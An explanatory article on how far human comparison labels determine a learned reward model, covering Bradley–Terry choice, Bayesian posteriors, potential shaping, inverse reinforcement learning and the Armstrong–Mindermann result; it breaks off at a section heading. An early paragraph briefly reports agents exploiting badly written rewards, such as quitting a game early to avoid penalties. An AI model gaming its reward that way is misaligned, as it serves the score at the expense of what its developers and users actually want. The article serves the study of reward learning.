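# How much human feedback constrains a learned reward model: identifiability and posterior concentration

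## How human choices become a reward function

A reward model is a program that gives an AI system's output a number for how good it is. Developers fit the scoring rule to people's judgements of outputs, rather than writing it themselves, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. The rule is fitted to a limited number of human choices but must also score outputs nobody has looked at, and how far those choices determine the rule is a statistical question.

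A reward function is any rule that gives each output, or each course of behaviour, a number for its quality. A reward model is a reward function learned from human judgements, now usually a language model that outputs a single number. The people who supply the judgements are called raters. In each comparison, a rater chooses the better of two outputs, and that choice is the label. The policy is the rule the trained AI system uses to pick its outputs.

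### Collecting the comparisons

Developers use learned reward functions because good ones are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. It also cites systems that exploited carelessly written reward rules, such as agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Asking people to score each action directly is not much better, because few can give consistent numbers at the pace training needs, but they can more easily pick the better of two options.

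In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this idea up to modern neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. They could also call the two equal or decline to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and no task needed more than about five hours of a person's time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula.

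Researchers collected human feedback on a larger scale for language models. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors and assembled 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together as one training example fixed the overfitting.

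*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example of a label from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more accurate and much longer, but the label does not record which of these qualities decided the choice.

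Raters often record how strongly they prefer one answer, not just which one they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales for this, though developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. He puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. Partly because of this cost, language models now supply many of the labels, and the reward model is fitted to them in the same way as to human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. Outsiders do not know what mix the leading laboratories use.

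### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, a developer must assume something about how raters choose. The assumed rule is the choice model: it links a rater's reward function to the probability of each answer. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

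The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often the stronger one wins.

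*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out a derivation of the curve. Suppose the rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, drawn separately for each answer, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. Under this model, a rater who picks the worse answer 27% of the time has a definite preference but perceives the rewards imprecisely.

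The formula above also fixes how random a rater's choices are for a given difference in reward. This randomness is measured by the temperature, which the formula sets to 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the rewards by a coefficient β, the inverse of the temperature. With β = 2, a rater has an 88% chance of choosing the better option when the rewards differ by 1, and as β grows without limit, the chance of error falls to zero.

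### Fitting the reward

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward function that makes the raters' labels most probable. In practice, this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 higher, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes r(chosen) up and r(rejected) down to reverse their order. Suppose 73 raters out of 100 prefer A to B. The average loss is then lowest when r(A) − r(B) is ln(73/27), or 0.99, so the fitted difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A.

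The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

The fit takes a familiar form when the reward is linear. Let φ(A) be a list of numbers describing answer A, its features, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, r(A) = w·φ(A). Then

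r(A) − r(B) = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)),

and the probability of choosing A is σ of that expression. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature differences as inputs, the label as the outcome and no constant term. In a language model, as Liu and colleagues explain, φ is the network's own internal summary of the prompt and the answer, a list of 4,096 numbers for the model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Developers replace the network's last layer with the weights w. They then usually train everything together, so that the features shift as well, and the regression is exact only for as long as the features stay put. It is still the best guide to what the labels can and cannot determine.

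### Keeping track of the alternatives

Maximum likelihood returns one reward function and gives no hint of how many others would have done as well. Bayes' rule keeps all of them in view:

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) × p(r).

Here D stands for the labels. The prior, p(r), is the probability given to each reward function before anyone has seen a label. The likelihood, p(D | r), is the probability of the labels if r were the rater's reward function. It comes from the choice model and, for independent labels, is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The posterior, p(r | D), is the probability of each reward function given the labels. It is proportional (∝) to the prior times the likelihood, so these products must be scaled to add up to one.

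Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) used the rule to infer rewards from an expert's actions, and Jeon and colleagues extended it to comparisons, corrections and the act of switching a robot off. The full calculation is infeasible for a large neural network, so developers use a single best fit, but it is practical with a handful of features. In robotics, for example, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a posterior over the reward weights and updates it after every answer. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) takes a middle way. It centres a normal prior on an existing reward function and looks for the single most probable reward given the labels, which amounts to the ordinary fit plus a penalty for moving away from the starting point.

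A reward function, or some aspect of it, is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, assuming the choice model is correct. Posterior concentration means that, as labels accumulate, posterior probability gathers around one reward function or one set of indistinguishable reward functions. Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of question asked, and concentration also depends on the number of answers.

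### An example with two features

Suppose each answer has just two features, accuracy and brevity, and the rater's true weights are (2, −1). A unit of accuracy adds 2 to the reward, and a unit of brevity subtracts 1 because this rater likes a full explanation. Suppose also that the developer, who does not know the weights, always asks the rater to compare two answers, one of which is one unit more accurate and one unit briefer than the other.

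The reward difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the rater picks the first answer 73% of the time. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) also give a difference of 1, as do weights of (−1, 2), which describe a rater who dislikes accuracy and loves brevity. All three sets of weights predict the same behaviour on every question in the dataset. They give different predictions about whether the rater would prefer an accurate long answer to an inaccurate short one, but the developer never asked for that comparison.

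| Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Accurate and short beats inaccurate and long | Accurate and long beats inaccurate and short |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 73% | 95% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| (−1, 2) | 73% | 5% |

Suppose we add a fourth candidate, with weights of (1, 1), which predicts 88%, and give each of the four a prior probability of one quarter. If 73 of 100 labels favor the accurate short answer, Bayes' rule makes the fourth candidate about 4,300 times less probable than each of the others, with a posterior probability below 0.01%. The other three each have a posterior probability of about one third, and a million more labels of the same kind would not separate them. These comparisons identify the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If we allowed all pairs of weights, the posterior would concentrate on the line of reward functions whose weights add up to 1.

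One question of the missing kind, which pairs an accurate long answer with an inaccurate short one, would distinguish the three candidates better than the million questions do. If the rater prefers the accurate long answer once, the candidates' probabilities become 64%, 33% and 3%. The South African example is a question of this kind, with a wordy correct answer and a two-word wrong one.

### Three ways for feedback to fall short

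In the example, some rewards fit the data equally well, and only asking a different question will help separate them. Jeon and colleagues give a less contrived case, in which a robot can cross a rug or go round it to reach a goal. A person who prefers the path around the rug rules out every reward function on which crossing it is good, but since both paths end at the goal, the label carries no information about what reaching the goal is worth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the labels may teach a chatbot when to refuse and how to format its replies without teaching it much about subtle truthfulness. Reward functions that no amount of the given data can tell apart form an equivalence class. They may agree on everything the raters saw and still disagree about the outputs that training later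 pushes the policy towards.

Feedback can also fail when the questions are right but there are too few labels to average out chance. A rater who picks the better answer 73% of the time has about a 10% chance of picking it five times or fewer in ten labels. The fitted difference will then be zero or have the wrong sign. More labels fix this. Under standard conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. Its size for a given number of labels depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the labels separate nearby rewards.

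The choice model may also be wrong, in which case more labels only make the developer more confident in a wrong answer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies one such error, in which the developer is mistaken about the options the person was choosing between. This error is fairly unlikely with comparisons, because both options are on the screen. The shape of the curve relating reward difference to choice probability is a greater worry. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate approaches zero as the reward difference grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the probability of any choice at 95%.

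Suppose the rater in the example answers at random 10% of the time, and the developer, now asking both kinds of question in the table, fits the plain Bradley–Terry model. The true rates of choice are 71% and 91%, instead of the 73% and 95% expected without random answers. With unlimited labels, the fitted weights settle at (1.58, −0.70) instead of (2, −1), which understates the rater's taste for long answers relative to accuracy. The developer can't detect the mistake from these data, because two weights can match two rates perfectly. A third question, about answers that differ only by one unit of accuracy, would reveal it, but the gap is small. The fitted weights predict 83%, and the rater's real rate is 84%.

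## What unlimited comparisons would determine

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the developer has unlimited labels. Any remaining doubt about the reward function then comes from the kind of question raters are asked. For most kinds, it is known exactly which reward functions fit the labels.

### Single answers

Chatbot raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Since their labels depend only on the difference between the two rewards, a developer could add 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, subtract 3 from the reward of every answer to another, and still predict the same choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) therefore defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x.

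Within a prompt, the comparisons determine every reward difference between answers as long as they link all the answers. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, then A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, so A's is 3 higher than C's even if nobody compared the two. If no chain of comparisons joins two groups of answers, each group's rewards can shift by a separate constant. This is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) limits the result to reward differences on the part of the answer space that the comparisons cover.

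The free constant makes no difference to the usual kind of training. Developers typically look for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is the weight of the penalty and π₀ is the original model, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount. For example, take two answers that the original model gives equally often, with λ = 1. Rewards of 2 and 1 lead to a policy that gives them 73% and 27% of the time, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to fit the policy to the labels directly, with no separate reward model.

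Other uses require comparing rewards across prompts, which the labels provide no basis for. For example, a developer might keep only the answers that score above 5, or look for the prompts on which a chatbot does worst.

### Behaviour over time

A robot or a game-playing program earns reward over many steps, and the standard model of this is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to a next state s′ with a probability set by the environment's dynamics. The agent then receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A complete run is a trajectory, and a piece of one is a fragment. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, which is between 0 and 1.

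*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what various kinds of feedback leave undetermined about the reward function in this setting. It treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into something observable, such as a rater's choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. Two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class if f gives the same result for both. The division of all possible reward functions into these classes is called the invariance partition of f.

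The same idea applies to how the developer will use the reward. Let g be the function that maps a reward function to, for example, its optimal policy. Confusing two reward functions does no harm if g gives the same result for both. The data are therefore good enough for the purpose if every group of f lies inside a single group of g. A developer can check this before collecting any labels.

### Potential shaping

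The most important of these ambiguities is potential shaping. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states that end the task. Then change the reward of every step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives credit for entering a state with a high potential and pays the credit back on leaving.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a dock and can carry a parcel to an office through the hall or the kitchen. It can also break down at the dock, which ends the task. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 3 for the dock, 10 for the hall and 0 for everything else.

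| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Hall to office | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Dock to kitchen | 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −1 |
| Kitchen to office | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Breakdown at dock | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |

With the true reward, the hall route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the kitchen route 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and a breakdown 0. With the shaped reward, the returns are 6, 3.5 and −3. The two columns differ at almost every step, but the shaped return of every complete run is lower by 3, the potential of the dock. This happens with any potentials, because the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the return changes only by the starting state's potential. A rater who compares complete runs prefers the hall to the kitchen 92% of the time under either column.

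### What each kind of comparison fixes

Skalse and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each kind of comparison. In the table below, "noisy" means choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature, and "noiseless" means the rater always picks the option with the higher return.

| What the rater compares | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, noisy (Theorem 3.8) | Nothing |
| Whole trajectories, noisy (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
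| Fragments, noiseless (Theorem 3.10) | At least the scale; at most any change that keeps the order of the steps' rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Whole trajectories, noiseless (Theorem 3.11) | At least the scale and the shaping in Theorem 3.9, sometimes more |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, noiseless (Theorem 3.12) | Exactly the scale and the shaping in Theorem 3.9 |

In every row, the rewards of steps the rater can never see are also undetermined. These are the steps the environment makes impossible, for fragments, or the steps that no run from a starting state can reach, for whole trajectories.

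Theorem 3.8 shows that unlimited comparisons determine even the zero point of the reward. In the proof, the rater compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the rater prefers the step from dock to kitchen over the empty fragment 88% of the time, the log-odds of that preference give the step's reward, which is 2. Comparing the robot's two possible opening moves also distinguishes the true reward from the shaped one. A rater with the true reward prefers the move into the kitchen 88% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 0.1%.

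Real raters, though, usually compare two clips of the same length rather than a clip with nothing, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes no label. This matters when the agent can choose how long the task lasts. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 can finish in one step for a reward of 1, or idle for a step and then collect the 1, for a return of 0.9. Adding 1 to every step makes finishing at once worth 2 and idling first worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the robot idles. Equal-length clips that stop before the task ends cannot rule out this second reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the constant as a known weakness of models in which raters add up the rewards within a clip, and reduces the problem by adding synthetic comparisons. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective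 Problems* (2026), the reward is easier to identify if raters judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

Comparisons of whole trajectories determine the difference in return between any two trajectories, leaving one additive constant unknown. If raters could give the exact return of each trajectory, this would determine only that constant in addition (Theorem 3.7). Shaping with a potential of zero at the starting states would still be undetectable. The theorem assumes that raters compare trajectories from different starting states. A chatbot's prompt is a kind of starting state, and raters don't normally compare answers to different prompts, so the constant can vary between prompts.

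### What a rater's mistakes reveal

A rater who makes mistakes gives more information than one who doesn't, because under the Bradley–Terry model the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the reward difference. If the hall route were worth 6.6 instead of 9, a noisy rater would prefer it to the kitchen 52% of the time instead of 92%. A noiseless rater would prefer it every time in both cases, so the labels would show only which route has the higher reward.

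A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best route when the agent can't be sure which outcome it will get. Suppose that the robot can reach the hall only by an icy ramp, and that half of its attempts end in a breakdown. If a successful hall run returns 9 and a breakdown returns 0, trying for the hall is worth 4.5 on average, and the robot should go through the kitchen for 6.5. If a successful hall run returns 20 instead, the ramp is worth 10 on average and the robot should take it, but a noiseless rater would give the same labels as before because the ranking is still hall, kitchen, breakdown.

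Lotteries solve this problem even if the rater makes no mistakes. The developer asks whether the rater would prefer the kitchen run for certain or a gamble between the hall run and a breakdown. If the hall is worth 9, the rater is indifferent when the gamble has a 72% chance of giving the hall run. If the hall is worth 20, the rater is indifferent at 32.5%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this method in the 1940s to put numbers on preferences. As in their theory, it does not determine the unit or the zero point.

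Noiseless comparisons of fragments can also constrain the sizes of rewards, because a fragment's return is the sum of its discounted rewards. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, and only a change of scale preserves this tie. In another of their examples, the agent earns a positive reward on its first step and nothing afterwards, so any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons. How much the comparisons determine depends on the environment, which is why Theorem 3.10 gives only an upper and a lower limit.

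All of this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Suppose a rater presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, regardless of how far apart the options are. The better option then wins 90% of the time whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100, so even unlimited comparisons determine only the order of the options. Information about how much better one option is comes from an assumption about how the error rate changes with the gap between the options.

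*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that a single curve of unknown shape links reward differences to choice probabilities. If raters prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C, the two reward gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C must be twice as large. With at least three possible answers and a rich enough set of such triples, these relations still determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt and an overall scale. The scale can't be determined because larger rewards with a flatter curve predict the same choices. The scale does affect training with a fixed penalty. In the earlier example with two answers, doubling the rewards moves the policy from 73% to 88%. Kallus avoids this problem by fixing how far the policy may move from the original model instead of fixing the penalty.

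Comparisons determine even less if the noise differs from one answer to the next. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's perceived reward as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both. For instance, doubling every mean and spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. To solve this, the paper also uses judgements of whether an answer clears each of two fixed standards. If an answer clears a standard set at 0 in 84% of judgements and one set at 1 in 50%, its mean and spread must both be 1.

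Without any assumption about the noise, even unlimited comparisons don't determine the order in which a rater values the options. A rater who picks A over B 60% of the time may value B more on average, if the errors are skewed enough. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from this impossibility and shows that data on how long people take to choose can reveal the order.

### Learning from demonstrations instead

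Before researchers fitted rewards to comparisons, they tried to infer them from an expert's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal, and found a great many. They always include the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that watching the expert in more environments never rules this reward out. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the candidates, picking the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

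Skalse and colleagues exclude the zero reward by assuming that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. Even then, the expert's behavior can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same optimal actions (Theorem 3.2). An observer who sees the delivery robot always go through the hall learns that the kitchen route is worth less than 9, but it might be worth 6.5 or −1,000.

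An imperfect expert is again more informative. If the expert picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value (the action counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model), the demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of the same action (Theorem 3.3). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity from shaping remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones.

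The remaining reward functions can be very different from the true one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the expert's own choice probability is always among them. In the delivery example, if the expert goes through the hall 92% of the time, this reward is −0.08 for choosing the hall and −2.58 for choosing the kitchen. It reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly but gives nothing for reaching the office, which is the purpose of the trip. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show the same thing numerically in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They gave their learner complete information about the expert's policy and the environment, and it matched the policy closely but got the reward wrong.

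Comparisons of whole trajectories leave less of the reward undetermined than demonstrations do. They determine the relative value of different starting states, which an expert never chooses between, and they distinguish between different outcomes of the same action. Combining several kinds of feedback can reduce the ambiguity further, but only if their ambiguities differ, and Skalse and colleagues find that within one environment most kinds have much the same ambiguities. Variety in the environment helps more. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or from experts with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

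### Ambiguity that a use can tolerate

Most of the remaining ambiguity in the reward doesn't matter if the aim is to find the best policy for the environment in which the data were collected. Potential shaping changes the return of every run from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best run stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and also proved that, apart from rescaling, shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Rewards for steps that the agent can never reach don't affect which policy is best either. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons, exact returns and demonstrations all determine an optimal policy, but that noiseless comparisons do not always do so, for the reason the icy ramp illustrates.

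This conclusion assumes that training finds the optimum. Shaping can change how hard the optimum is to find, and Ng, Harada and Russell studied shaping because well-chosen potentials make learning much faster. In the shaped column of the robot's table, the reward for choosing the hall arrives on the first step instead of the last. Two reward models that are equivalent in theory may therefore produce different policies after the same amount of training.

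A yes-or-no test of equivalence also doesn't distinguish a small loss from a disaster. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the size of the loss. For each possible decision, they find the largest loss it could lead to under any of the remaining reward functions, and they choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. In the icy ramp example, suppose the only open question is whether the hall run is worth 9 or 20. The robot could lose 3.5 by choosing the kitchen (if the ramp is really worth 10) and 2 by choosing the ramp (if it is really worth 4.5), so the ramp is the safer of the two routes by this standard. They use the worst-case loss of the best choice to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

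### When the environment changes

Developers often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, for example when they train a robot in a simulator. Ambiguity that was harmless in the first environment can then become serious, and S′-redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a courtyard where it rains half the time. The true reward is 4 if the parcel arrives dry and 0 if it arrives wet, which averages 2. A reward of −6 for dry and 10 for wet also averages 2. An expert who maximizes expected reward behaves identically under both, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. If the robot then moves to a city where the parcel stays dry 90% of the time, crossing a courtyard is worth 3.6 under the true reward and −4.4 under the other.

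Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that, for any value of crossing the courtyard in the new city, some reward function that fits the old data produces that value. For example, a reward of 124.5 for dry and −120.5 for wet averages 2 in the old city and 100 in the new one. The proof requires solving two equations, one for each city, with at least two unknowns, and a solution always exists if the probabilities differ at all. The theorem covers every kind of data that depends only on the long-run values of actions, including all the demonstrations above.

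It does not cover noisy comparisons of trajectories, because the rater sees what happened in each one. A rater with the true reward who compares a dry delivery with an otherwise identical wet one at the end of a single step prefers the dry one 98% of the time, which rules out the other two reward functions. The problem would return if raters compared the average results of two policies, a kind of feedback that Lazzati and Metelli also consider. No comparison from the old city constrains the reward for a step that was impossible there. If it never snowed in training, the reward for delivering a parcel covered in snow is whatever the learning algorithm fills in.

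The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the successor state, s′. Many researchers use simpler rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Reward then can't be redistributed among successor states, and the theorem no longer applies. But the simpler form assumes something about what people want. In this example, it would assume that the rater doesn't care whether the parcel gets wet, unless the developer adds the parcel's condition to the description of the environment.

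The simpler form does not make transfer safe either. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, but only if the added credit depends on where the agent actually ends up. If the hall door in the delivery robot example now opened onto a dead end where the task stops with no further reward, the door would be worth 0 under the true reward and the kitchen route 6.5. A developer who had only comparisons of whole runs might have learned the table's shaped column instead, with its reward of 6 attached to the action of going through the hall door. The robot would then value the door at 6 and the kitchen route at 3.5, and walk into the dead end. Comparisons of single steps in the old building would have prevented this, since they show that going through the hall door earned no reward in itself.

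## Separating what people want from how they choose

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows the rule that turns a rater's rewards into choices. In practice, the developer must infer both the reward and the rule from the same labels, and different combinations of the two can predict the same choices.

### Temperature and the scale of the reward

If T is the temperature, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

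P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T).

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's and the temperature T is 1, so the rater picks A 73% of the time. If the gap and T are both 2, the rater still picks A 73% of the time, because the probability depends only on their ratio. Doubling all the rewards and the temperature together leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot distinguish a careless rater with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. Most developers set T to 1, so the scale of the learned reward reflects both how strong the preferences are and how careful the rater is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly do the same, but they note that changing T is no longer equivalent to rescaling the reward if the training loss has another term that depends on the size of the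 rewards.

If the temperature is the same for every question, the labels leave only the scale of the reward undetermined. If it varies, the developer can also get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the earlier rater, with weights of 2 for accuracy and −1 for brevity, finds accuracy hard to check, so the temperature is 2 when answers differ only in accuracy and 1 when they differ only in length. The rater then picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time when the answers differ by one unit of accuracy, and picks the longer answer equally often when they differ by one unit of length. A developer who assumes a temperature of 1 throughout learns weights of 1 and −1, and concludes that one extra unit of length makes up for one lost unit of accuracy, when this rater would actually need two.

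If every question could have its own temperature, the labels would show only which answer has the higher reward, because any gap in reward can produce any win rate between 50% and 100% at some temperature. If the temperature could also be negative, the labels wouldn't show which answer has the higher reward either. A rater with a negative temperature tends to pick the worse answer, so flipping the signs of both the temperature and all the rewards leaves the probability of every label unchanged.

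### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this. They use the word "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, such as a rater's choice model. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and carelessness. They assume that an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They first prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour.

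Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them. Whatever policy an AI system adopts, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the data.

One response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They list three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour.

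| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and acts as observed | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they want least |

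All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Applying any planner that fits to its reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation, including the true one, can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each explanation in the table is that program plus a few extra lines. Reversing the sign of the true reward also adds little complexity, because a person who wants the opposite of everything, and plans to get as little of it as possible, can be described by adding two minus signs to the true explanation.

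Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but leave this as a conjecture. A credible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone must decide how much of each price comes from the bias and how much from liking the product. People disagree about such judgements across and within cultures, and even change their own minds when the questions are reordered. The behaviour does not contain the information in these decisions, so including it makes the program longer.

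The case against simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the true explanation were among the shortest, its mirror image, with the reward negated, would be about equally short. If the prior gives the two the same weight, their rewards average to zero, and a system that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer one action to another.

A more serious weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the true explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to languages in which basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, take little code. The restriction seems mild, because a language that made the true explanation short would need a built-in theory of human psychology, and the true explanation would then be identified by that theory instead of by simplicity.

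### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone. These assumptions are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

They illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The rewards for the outcome of this hand are exactly opposite under the two motives, but both lead her to call. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would help an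 observer tell the motives apart only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly once she is well informed.

The strongest reply to the theorem is that quite weak assumptions of this kind can rule out the absurd explanations. Assuming that raters usually pick the better answer on at least one question where it is obvious rules out the reversed reward. The Bradley–Terry model with a positive temperature rules out all three absurd explanations, provided that the rater's choices aren't all coin flips and that rewards belong to the answers rather than to the act of choosing. The theorem therefore leaves room for learning rewards from people, but only with some assumption about human rationality in addition to the data.

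An observer could also study how a person reaches a decision, not just the decision itself. Alice's motive would be plain if her brain contained one step that estimates Bob's hand from the visible cards and another that calls when the estimate is favourable. But the observer would first have to decide which brain activity represents the cards, and that also requires assumptions.

A third option is a calibration task, in which the developer gives the rater a known goal and measures how well the rater pursues it. This shows how the planner acts on that goal, but under the theorem it could still act differently on the rater's own goals. The developer therefore has to assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing assigned goals and their own. Experimenters can partly test this assumption by calibrating on one known goal and predicting choices on another, which makes it easier to defend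 than most normative assumptions.

### Summed reward or regret

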